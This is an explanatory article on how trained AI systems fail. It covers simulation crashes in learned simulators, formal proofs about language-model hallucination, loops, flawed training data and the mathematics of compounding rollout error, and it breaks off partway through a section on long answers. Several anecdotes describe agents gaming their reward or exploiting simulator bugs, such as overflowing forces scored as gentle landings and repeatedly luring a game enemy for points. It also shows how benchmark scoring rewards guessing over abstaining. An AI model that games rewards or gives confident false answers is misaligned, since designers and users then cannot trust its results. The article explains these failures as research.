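# How trained AI systems fail: simulation crashes, hallucination, loops and flawed training data

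## What a trained system is and the four ways it fails

A trained system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. An automatic procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples, so nobody writes out the rules for turning an input into an output. Chatbots, weather models, robot controllers and programs that predict the forces between atoms are all made this way. Most of them are neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple arithmetic.

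Trained systems fail in ways that ordinary software rarely does, and four failures recur across very different fields. A simulation with a trained part can crash. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can produce fluent but false statements. Text generators and agents can repeat themselves without making progress. Any trained system can inherit faults from its training examples.

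### How training works

The system's adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a network with 1,417,789 weights that predicts how ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, will move. This example is small enough to follow from end to end. The network takes in the robot's last 32 states, each a list of 45 numbers such as joint angles and body speed, along with the commands to its 12 joints. It then predicts how the state will change over the next fiftieth of a second.

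Before training, the weights hold random values and the predictions are worthless. A loss function turns the gap between prediction and recording into a single number. In a simple form it is the average squared gap over $N$ examples,

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f_w(x_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights, $x_i$ for an input, $y_i$ for the recorded outcome and $f_w(x_i)$ for the network's prediction. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises, so each step moves every weight slightly the other way:

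$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each step uses a small batch of examples, because going through all the data every time would be slow. Singh used a common refinement of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 256 excerpts and 2,500 steps. Training took under an hour on a 2017 laptop.

The procedure only improves the fit to the examples, so it matters a great deal what they cover. The training distribution is the range of cases the examples come from, along with how often each case occurs. Singh's recording holds 200 seconds of a simulated robot trotting on flat ground, and the robot never falls. Falls are therefore outside the training distribution, and no example pushed the weights towards predicting one correctly. Researchers use the term distribution shift when the cases a system meets in use differ from those it trained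 on. Lai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Climate Physics and Simulations*, warn that trained models are not suited to predicting a system substantially different from the one that produced their data. This is a problem for climate projection because nobody has observations of the future climate.

Training involves chance in at least two places, the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes both, and two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights. Sometimes they also behave differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists learning that works with only one seed among the symptoms of unstable training. Developers can also choose the order themselves. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a survey of training data for large language models, cites work in which moving from simple to complex tasks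 gave better results than a random order.

### Language models and agents

A language model trains on one task, which is to predict the next word from the words before it. (Strictly the unit is a token, a word or a piece of one.) Nobody has to label the examples, because every word in a text is already the right answer for the words that precede it. The trained network gives each candidate word $i$ a score $z_i$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

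$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is. If three candidate words have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 78, 20 and 2% at 0.5, and about 47, 33 and 19% at 2. At a temperature of zero the program always takes the most likely word, which is called greedy decoding.

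This first pass over a large body of text is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Post-training then adjusts that model using examples of good answers, people's ratings or automatic rewards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes post-training as refining the base model, often to reduce false statements.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The system that acts is called the agent, its surroundings are the environment, and its learned rule for choosing actions is its policy. A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the model's text as commands, for instance to a web browser,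 and returns the results to the model as new text.

### Simulation crashes

A simulation crash happens when a simulation run ends in invalid numbers or physically impossible states. This can happen when a learned simulator, a trained model that replaces all or part of a physical simulation's equations, breaks down. It can also happen when a trained agent drives a simulator, often a hand-written one, into states its programmers never allowed for.

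Simulations of liquid copper show how a learned simulator can break down. Molecular dynamics programs compute the force on every atom, move the atoms a tiny distance and repeat. Calculating exact forces takes a lot of computation, so Tai, Ogbebor and Freitas (2026), in *Stable Machine Learning Potentials for Liquid Metals via Dataset Engineering*, trained a model to predict the forces from snapshots of quantum-mechanical simulations. Simulations of solid copper, and of liquid copper near its melting point of 1358 K, ran without trouble. Hotter runs became unstable partway through and crashed, although the training data included snapshots at up to 2500 K. The snapshots rarely showed atoms very close together, and the forces the model predicted for such pairs had no physical basis.

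Not every breakdown is so visible. In simulations of aspirin, *Teachers that teach the irrelevant* (*Teachers that teach the irrelevant*, 2025) 

records two kinds of failure. Two hydrogen atoms may be squeezed together, collide and fly apart under an enormous force. Or a single hydrogen may drift away from its carbon at no cost in energy, while the program runs on without any numerical alarm. Researchers therefore have to draw a line somewhere. *Beyond Force Metrics* (2025) counts a run as failed once any bond length departs from its reference value by more than 0.5 ångström, a large share of a typical bond. *Accuracy and Efficiency Benchmarks of Pretrained Machine Learning Potentials for Molecular Simulations* (2026) adds a check for sudden peaks in temperature.

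*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an early case of an agent breaking a simulator. In 1997, an engineer named Feldt tried to develop software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using an evolutionary algorithm, which varies candidate programs at random and keeps the best scorers. It produced near-perfect solutions almost at once, but they applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also exploit simulator flaws. Dharna and colleagues retell how agents playing hide-and-seek pushed ramps through the walls of their simulated room, and *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the original study, shows others riding on boxes to get into a shelter.

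Some impossible states are not caused by any trained part. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained robot policy that correctly placed a can in a basket. The hand-written physics engine then wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one step, and the benchmark recorded this as a failure of the policy.

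### Hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model should have abstained, meaning it should have said that it did not know.

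False answers can also concern simple facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Taxonomies of hallucination distinguish answers that contradict the user's prompt, as here, from answers that contradict the outside world, as with the birthday. Hallucinations have become less common, according to the International AI Safety Report's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, carried by AAP.

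### Loops

A system is in a loop when it repeats the same text or actions without progress towards its goal. In text, it may repeat a sentence until it reaches a length limit. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from the video game Pokémon Red. A developer, Whidden, rewarded an agent for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen, to encourage it to explore. The agent left the first room and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing slightly new screens. Raising the threshold for novelty fixed the problem.

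That agent was doing well by the measure of its reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes another agent that did well by the same measure, playing the Atari game Q\*bert by repeatedly luring an enemy off the platform for points until the game's time limit. "Progress" in the definition has to mean progress towards what the designer wanted, or neither case would count as a loop.

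### Faults inherited from training data

Here the system fits its examples well, but the examples are flawed. In another experiment from the 2018 collection, simulated creatures had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers presented the two in strict alternation. The evolved networks ignored the objects and reversed their last response, which worked every time until the researchers randomized the order.

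Wu's catalogue of flaws in language models' training data includes factual errors, duplicates, lack of variety, social bias, an imbalance between subjects, and data poisoning, which is the deliberate insertion of harmful examples. Model collapse also belongs here. It is the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

Flawed data does not always do harm. The robot recording contained ten episodes joined without markers, so 3.5% of the training excerpts ran from the end of one episode into the start of another. Singh made 32 comparisons between models trained with and without these excerpts, and none showed harm. Clean data also does not guarantee correct output. Wu attributes factual hallucinations to low-quality text, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual training objective would produce errors even if the text contained none.

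### Where output becomes input

In crashes, loops and model collapse, the system's output returns as its input. In a learned simulator, each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction, $x_{t+1} = f_w(x_t)$, and a series of these predictions is called a rollout. The robot model's released evaluation code makes 368 predictions in a row, covering about 7.4 seconds of motion, and a small early error can grow along the way. Weather models step forward the same way, and Lai and colleagues report that some produce unstable or unphysical circulations beyond ten days.

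A text generator uses the word it just produced as input for the next one, and at a temperature of zero, no random choice can break a repetition once it has started. An agent's actions determine what it meets next, so one that stays beside the flowers meets more flowers. In the slowest cycle, text from one model ends up on the web and then in the training data for its successor. Only part of the fourth failure, flawed training data, involves such a cycle, because a training text can also contain ordinary factual errors that arise without one.

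Hallucination does not depend on feedback. A model can give the false birthday "01-01" as a single short answer, with no earlier mistake to build on. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to fitting a model to the distribution of language, and give little weight to the fact that it generates words one at a time. Feedback can still make hallucination worse, because the model generates the rest of a long answer from text that includes any false statement it has already made.

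### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study these failures by six main methods, and each method suits a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Must every system that meets certain assumptions fail, and at least how often? | Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on the errors of base models |
| Controlled experiment | Does changing one thing, such as the training data, change the failure? | Tai and colleagues' copper runs, which became stable after training on data with closer atoms |
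| Internal measurement | What goes on inside the network when it fails? | Signals of factual accuracy in a language model's internal activity, in work that Kalai and colleagues cite |
| Test of a finished system | How often does this system fail on these tasks? | Zhou and colleagues' count of ejected objects in robot benchmarks |
| Audit | What do the training examples contain, and what do they lack? | Singh's finding that the robot recording holds no falls |
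| Incident record | Has this happened when nobody set out to provoke it? | Most of the anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected |

Problems arise when people use one kind of evidence to answer a different kind of question. Singh gave 18 copies of the released robot model a little extra training, and all 18 then predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them produced walking policies that failed, so better prediction did not guarantee that a policy trained inside the simulator would walk well.

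Counting failures does not identify their cause. One robot policy failed 44 times on five container tasks, and in 40 of those episodes Zhou and colleagues found an object moving in a way that neither the robot nor gravity explained. To find the cause, they had to intervene by reducing a threshold in the engine's collision detection. The policy then succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before, and the unexplained ejections disappeared.

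Incident records have the opposite weakness. Dharna and colleagues chose 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new first-hand accounts, because they were surprising. The anecdotes establish that agents exploit simulators and get stuck on flowers, but not how often, because nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened.

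## Proofs about hallucination and what they assume

People cite two kinds of proof for the claim that hallucination is inevitable. One is a statistical argument that a base model fitting its training text well will get a certain share of facts wrong. The other, from the theory of computation, is an argument that no computer program can answer every possible question correctly. The two rely on very different assumptions.

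### Generating statements and sorting them

Kalai and colleagues set out to prove that base models make errors, which is difficult because some models never do. A model that always answers "I don't know" is never wrong, and neither is one that recites error-free training documents at random. But both do poorly at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the whole distribution of text, so the proof has to use the model's fit to that distribution.

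The central idea is to link generating true statements with sorting statements into true and false. The plausible statements form a finite set, made up of a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The training text follows a distribution $p$ and contains no errors, which is the easiest case for the model. The trained model gives each statement $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to statements in $E$.

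Kalai and colleagues call the sorting task Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random from $E$. Any language model can do the sorting: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise reject it. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements that this rule sorts wrongly, then

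$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the sizes of the two sets. The last term, $\delta$, compares how often the model generates statements that the rule accepts with how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

The proof deals separately with the rule's two kinds of mistake. Each false statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the sorting test. If the rule accepts one, the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. If the rule rejects valid statements that make up a share $q$ of the training distribution, they make up $q/2$ of the test. The model must give all rejected statements, valid and false, a total probability of about $q$ too, or $\delta$ would be large. Each rejected valid statement gets at most $1/|E|$, so together they get at most $|V|/|E|$, and the rest of the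 probability goes to false statements.

One person's birthday gives a simple check of the bound. Suppose the only possible statements are the 365 dates on which the person might have been born, and the model, whose training data doesn't include the true date, gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the true one. It is wrong on half of the test, which makes $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ equal to 1. There is one valid statement to 364 errors, and $\delta$ is zero because the rule accepts nothing. The bound is therefore $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, and the actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

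### Why the model has to be calibrated

The argument depends mainly on $\delta$, which measures a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes $\delta$ small. The usual pretraining loss is the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training text. If $\delta$ were not zero, a model could lower this loss by multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by a common factor, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1. So $\delta$ is zero for a model that has reached a minimum of the loss and is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

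There is some evidence that real base models behave this way. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This support is only indirect, because calibration on multiple-choice answers is not the same as calibration of the statements a model generates, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

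The bound implies that a model that makes no errors on facts it cannot know must be badly calibrated. But a badly calibrated model can still make these errors. In the birthday example, a model that always names the same wrong date has a $\delta$ of 1. This makes the bound zero or less, so it rules nothing out, even though the model is wrong every time.

### Facts that appear only once

Sorting is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala had already studied this case, using invented examples such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They proved that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. They had to assume that no unseen fact is far more probable than the other unseen ones. Their model of the problem had no prompts and no option to abstain, and the 2025 paper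 added both.

An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of things seen only once to predict how often something new will appear. If 20 of the first 100 butterflies caught belong to species caught only once, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. The same estimate applies to birthdays in training text, which may mention Einstein's many times but another person's only once, in an obituary. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of new birthday questions will be about people whose birthday is not in that data. This assumes that each person's birthday comes up in questions with the same frequency as in the training data.

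For those people, the model's answer cannot depend on the true date. The proof exploits this by imagining that chance picks the date only after training has ended, which leaves any guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. With $\text{sr}$ for the share of single mentions and $N$ for the number of training examples, the result for birthdays is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

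with a probability of at least 99%. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".

The third term is large unless $N$ is very large. With 20% single mentions and perfect calibration, the bound is 18.0% for a hundred million training examples and 7.7% for a million. For ten thousand it is negative, so it is useless. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method that memorises every date it has seen and otherwise guesses at random. With a hundred million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%, so the bound is nearly exact in this idealised world.

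Including plenty of "I don't know" answers in the training text does not solve the problem, because a calibrated model learns to give that answer about as often as it appears in the text and makes up a date the rest of the time. If the model instead abstained on every unseen birthday, $\delta$ would rise to about 20% and cancel the bound.

The theorem also doesn't account for some important hallucinations. Models often make up references to articles and books, although published titles usually appear many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists. Few of these titles should appear only once in the training data, so the bound gives no reason to expect many errors. In the *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the network may simply store titles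 less reliably than a database built from the same training data.

A model too crude for its task makes errors for the same kind of reason. Kalai and colleagues prove this for the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the two before it. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". Both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for each, whether "her mind" or "his mind", and must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues explain the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" similarly. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", and a related model that first spelled the word out letter by letter counted correctly.

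### Why guessing pays

All of this concerns base models, and post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Most of them give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

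Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A model whose answer has a probability $c$ of being right then expects

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is above zero exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3, and the model that is 30% sure expects $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$ points for guessing. It should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds. The *Nature* version has 3.)

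| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t=0$) | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

*Expected points for answering; abstaining always earns 0.*

The proof is simple, and Kalai and colleagues call it trivial. The claim that this marking explains hallucination in finished models needs two further premises: that the influential tests are marked this way, and that developers choose their data, methods and models with those scores in mind. On the first, Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 and a fair answer with some hallucinations 5 or 6.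 The second premise is plausible, but it is a claim about how companies work, which a theorem can't establish. The argument also assumes that the model knows how likely it is to be right. In the 2026 paper, four commercial models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, so they could at least respond to the marking scheme.

### The computability argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a different kind of argument, which doesn't use probabilities. It defines a formal world by a function $f$ that gives the only correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is some input on which its output differs from $f$'s. Training may use any number of correct examples and last for any finite time.

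The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to compare the sizes of infinite sets. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it works like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The last row reverses the answers on the diagonal, in bold, so every model is wrong at least once. Xu and colleagues extend the table to all possible inputs and an endless list of models, with a separate row for each stage of each model's training. A computer program must be able to produce the list, and such a list exists for all current language models. A program can then compute the correct answers by running the model in the matching row and changing its output. The same construction works against any single model, since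 the list can contain just one.

Xu and colleagues anticipated the objection that one wrong answer among infinitely many might not matter. In a second theorem, they make the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to the row with the same number. The model in row 50 is then wrong on question 50 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

Xu and colleagues consider their result more general than Kalai and Vempala's because it covers every computable model, not only calibrated ones. But they choose the correct answers to contradict the models, whereas the facts in the birthday proof are random and independent of the model. The chosen answers need not match any question that people ask. To connect the proof to real questions, Xu and colleagues treat the formal world as part of the real one, but the theorem does not identify which part.

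Xu and colleagues name some real tasks that are too hard for current models. One is to list every string of a given length made from a two-letter alphabet. There are more than a billion such strings at length 30, and the number doubles with each extra letter, so a model whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the length cannot list them all once the strings are long enough. But an incomplete list has little in common with a false birthday. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not account for hallucinations on problems that a model is computationally able to solve, and both the birthday and the letter count are such problems.

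*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the diagonal argument and draws a stronger conclusion, that hallucination-free language models are "mathematically impossible". Its printed proof that each model fails infinitely often contains a slip. The proof is supposed to return to each model repeatedly by using the remainder when $k$ is divided by $k+1$, but that remainder is always $k$, so each model comes up only once. The version by Xu and colleagues does not have this problem.

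Mohsin and colleagues have a better argument based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly in every case. If a model were wrong in only finitely many cases, a programmer could correct those with a table, and the result would be a program that Turing proved impossible. So any model that always answers yes or no must be wrong in infinitely many cases. Unlike the diagonal construction, this argument concerns a question people actually ask, for instance about a loop in their code. But the theorem doesn't cover models that can also answer "I don't know".

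### How much infinitely many errors matter

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but argue that the "innate" inevitability of hallucination cannot explain the problems of language models in practice.

A model can make infinitely many different errors and still err rarely. Suppose users ask the first question on the list half of the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. If a model is right on the first 30 questions and wrong on all the others, its users would get a wrong answer to about one in a billion of the questions they ask. With another distribution of questions, the same model could be wrong nearly all the time. The second theorem of Xu and colleagues does not specify a distribution of questions, so it is compatible with either outcome and does not rule out the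 objection that the errors might be negligible.

This objection does not apply to the statistical argument, which is about how often errors occur. If that argument's assumptions hold and a fifth of the birthday statements appear only once, the errors are common.

### Models that abstain or look things up

Neither argument rules out a model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, which the statistical bound allows because the program is badly calibrated as a model of language. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala had made the same qualification in 2023, despite the title of their paper.

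Xu and colleagues are less clear about whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Under a strict reading of their definition it does, since each input has only one correct output. But in their discussion they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they restrict their claim to useful models, which at some point answer a question from outside their training data. They write that any such model will hallucinate in some formal world. This may mean little. The calculator answers sums that nobody has given it before, and it is wrong only in formal worlds where sums have different answers from ours.

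Both arguments are also weaker when a model can look things up. The birthday proof assumes that the model's answer has no connection with the true date, but consulting a register of births creates one. Xu and colleagues concede that their theorem for single models does not apply when a model receives information about $f$ from outside its training examples, though they leave open how well this works in practice. However, a model with a fixed database is still a computer program, so the diagonal construction can produce a function that contradicts the two together. Retrieval avoids this only if the source is right about the questions that matter.

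Search does not remove every error either. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing. Search also does little to help a model count letters.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues accept that no model will ever be 100% accurate, because some real questions have no answer that anyone can find. But they deny that a model has to answer those questions falsely, since it can abstain. Neither proof addresses whether people would find a model useful if it abstained as often as this requires.

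### From a bound to a real product

Anyone using the birthday bound to predict how often a particular chatbot makes false statements would need to know the share of single mentions in its training text. This share is hard to guess because developers remove duplicate documents, which can turn a repeated fact into a single mention. Kalai and Vempala add that larger datasets may not lower the share, because in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however much data there is.

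They would also need to know $\delta$ for the finished model. Post-training tends to damage calibration, and once $\delta$ is as large as the share of single mentions, the bound allows any error rate, including zero.

Kalai and colleagues also assume that users' questions have the same frequencies as in the training data. They expect more errors if the frequencies differ, but there could also be fewer. If people mostly ask about celebrities, whose birthdays appear many times in the data, the error rate could be much lower than the share of birthdays mentioned only once suggests, and it could be much higher if they ask about their neighbours. The proof also counts a biography with one wrong date and a biography with ten inventions as one error each, although readers would trust the second less.

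## The mathematics of errors that feed back

The bounds on hallucination treat a model's answer as a single event. A rollout, a long text, or a series of models each trained on the previous one's output is a chain of events, and an early error can affect everything after it. The simplest mathematical models of all three use repeated multiplication. After 100 steps, a quantity that grows by 5% per step is about 130 times larger, and one that shrinks by 10% per step has almost vanished.

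### How errors grow in a rollout

Suppose a physical system moves from state $z$ to $f(z)$ in one step, while a learned simulator predicts $\hat f(z)$. The step error $\epsilon$ is the largest gap between $f(z)$ and $\hat f(z)$ for any state the rollout visits. The amplification factor $L$, or Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which one step of the true system can multiply the distance between two states. If $L$ is 1.05, two states 1 mm apart will be at most 1.05 mm apart one step later.

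Let $d_t$ be the distance between the simulated state $\hat z_t$ and the true state $z_t$ after $t$ steps. The next distance can't exceed the sum of two parts, the simulator's fresh error and the old distance after the true system has amplified it:

$$d_{t+1} \;\le\; \|\hat f(\hat z_t) - f(\hat z_t)\| + \|f(\hat z_t) - f(z_t)\| \;\le\; \epsilon + L\,d_t$$

If the rollout starts from the true state, $d_1$ is at most $\epsilon$, $d_2$ at most $\epsilon + L\epsilon$ and $d_3$ at most $\epsilon + L\epsilon + L^2\epsilon$. Adding up this series gives

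$$d_t \;\le\; \epsilon\,\frac{L^t - 1}{L - 1}$$

or simply $t\epsilon$ when $L$ is exactly 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proved a version for models that predict probabilities, and *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the version above. With a step error of 0.001, the bound depends almost entirely on $L$:

| Amplification factor | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
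|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 0.9$ | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| $L = 1$ | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| $L = 1.05$ | 0.013 | 0.209 | 2.610 |
| $L = 1.1$ | 0.016 | 1.164 | 137.8 |

When the error's growth factor per step is 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.01, however long the rollout. When the factor is 1.05, a better model helps little, because halving the error added at each step halves the bound on the total error, but that bound doubles again within about 14 steps.

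According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), factors above 1 are normal in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow, and in robot tasks that involve a lot of contact. The paper proposes predicting the state many steps ahead in a single jump, so there is no intermediate error to amplify. The jump is a different prediction task with its own error, so this helps only if that error grows more slowly with distance than the error of a step-by-step rollout.

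The bound is often far larger than the actual error. Over the 368 steps of Singh's robot rollout, a factor of 1.05 would allow an error of more than a million, which is meaningless for a joint angle. Most errors don't point in the direction that the system amplifies most. In a chaotic system that stays within limits, such as the weather, the error also stops growing once the simulated state is no closer to the true state than a randomly chosen one would be. For such reasons, *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) measures the amplification over several steps and uses it as a practical warning sign, not as a guaranteed constant.

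Most learned simulators of fluids and similar systems train on the output of conventional programs, which has errors of its own. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026) argues that a learned simulator can sometimes be more accurate than the program that produced its training data. In that case, some of the distance in the bound comes from the learned simulator's greater accuracy.

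### When the step error grows as well

The bound requires a limit on the step error in every state the rollout visits, but training provides only a low average error on the training distribution. As a rollout drifts, it reaches states increasingly unlike the training examples, so the simulator's predictions tend to get worse when the accumulated error is already large. One example is the copper simulations that crashed after two atoms came too close.

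A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the step error rises in proportion to the distance from the true path, from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon + c\,d_t$. Then

$$d_{t+1} \;\le\; \epsilon + (L + c)\,d_t$$

and the amplification factor has become $L + c$. With $L = 0.9$ and $c = 0.15$, the factor is 1.05. The true system damps errors, and with a constant step error of 0.001 the simulator would have stayed within 0.01 of it forever. The bound now allows an error of 2.6 after 100 steps.

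The derivation also works with the learned model's amplification factor in place of the true system's, as in *SJEPA* (2026) and *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026). The step error then only has to be small along the true path, where training examples are more likely to exist. But $L$ now describes how a neural network responds to slightly wrong inputs, and an ordinary one-step loss does not force it to stay below 1. *SJEPA* therefore treats accuracy over long rollouts as something to test separately from accuracy over one step.

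### A guarantee of stability

A climate model has to get the statistics of the weather right, but it doesn't have to predict the weather on a particular day decades ahead. To get the statistics right, its rollout must at least stay bounded. *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (Massy, Shamekh and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned simulator with a proof that its rollouts do.

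Their simulator draws each new state at random from a distribution that depends on the current one, because the variables it tracks don't fully determine what happens next. They measure the size of a state $x$ by $V(x) = 1 + \|x\|^2$, which they think of as energy, and prove that the expected size after one step satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t = x\big] \;\le\; a\,V(x) + c \qquad \text{with } a < 1$$

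This is a Foster–Lyapunov condition, a standard tool for random processes. It has the same form as the rollout bound, but it limits the size of the state, not its error. Applying it repeatedly shows that the expected size after $t$ steps is at most $a^t V(x_0) + c/(1-a)$. In the setting that Massy and colleagues found to work well in general, $a$ is about 0.37, so after ten steps less than 0.01% of the starting size remains in the bound, however large that size was.

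The factor stays below 1 because of how Massy and colleagues built the network. It generates each new state by combining four terms: a forcing term of limited strength, two that move energy between variables without changing the total, and a damping term that removes energy at or above a minimum rate. Training can adjust all four but can't reduce the damping below that minimum. The researchers prove that, with a little noise at every stage, the simulation settles into a single long-run distribution from any starting point, even under a constant outside force of any strength.

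The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, since a program that ignored its input and drew every state from the same bell curve would satisfy the condition too. The proof also applies only to an idealised simulator that works in continuous time, whereas a computer has to take finite steps.

Massy and colleagues relied on tests to assess accuracy, using Lorenz-96, a set of equations that serves as a simple stand-in for the atmosphere. In a version with 40 variables, an unconstrained network of the same general type came close to the right statistics but eventually diverged. In a harder version, the simulators were given only 36 of 396 variables. Among the diffusion models (a common type of generative network) tested on this version, the one with 500,000 weights had the lowest validation loss but was unstable. The constrained network remained stable at every size, but under an oscillating force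 of growing strength, its variance was accurate at first and then became less so.

### LeCun's argument about long answers

Text has no natural distance between a right and a wrong state, so the best-known argument about errors in text uses probabilities. It comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he presented it at New York University in September 2025. Suppose every word has the same chance $e$ of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers, and an answer that has left the set can't return. The chance that an answer of $n$ words is correct is then

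$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

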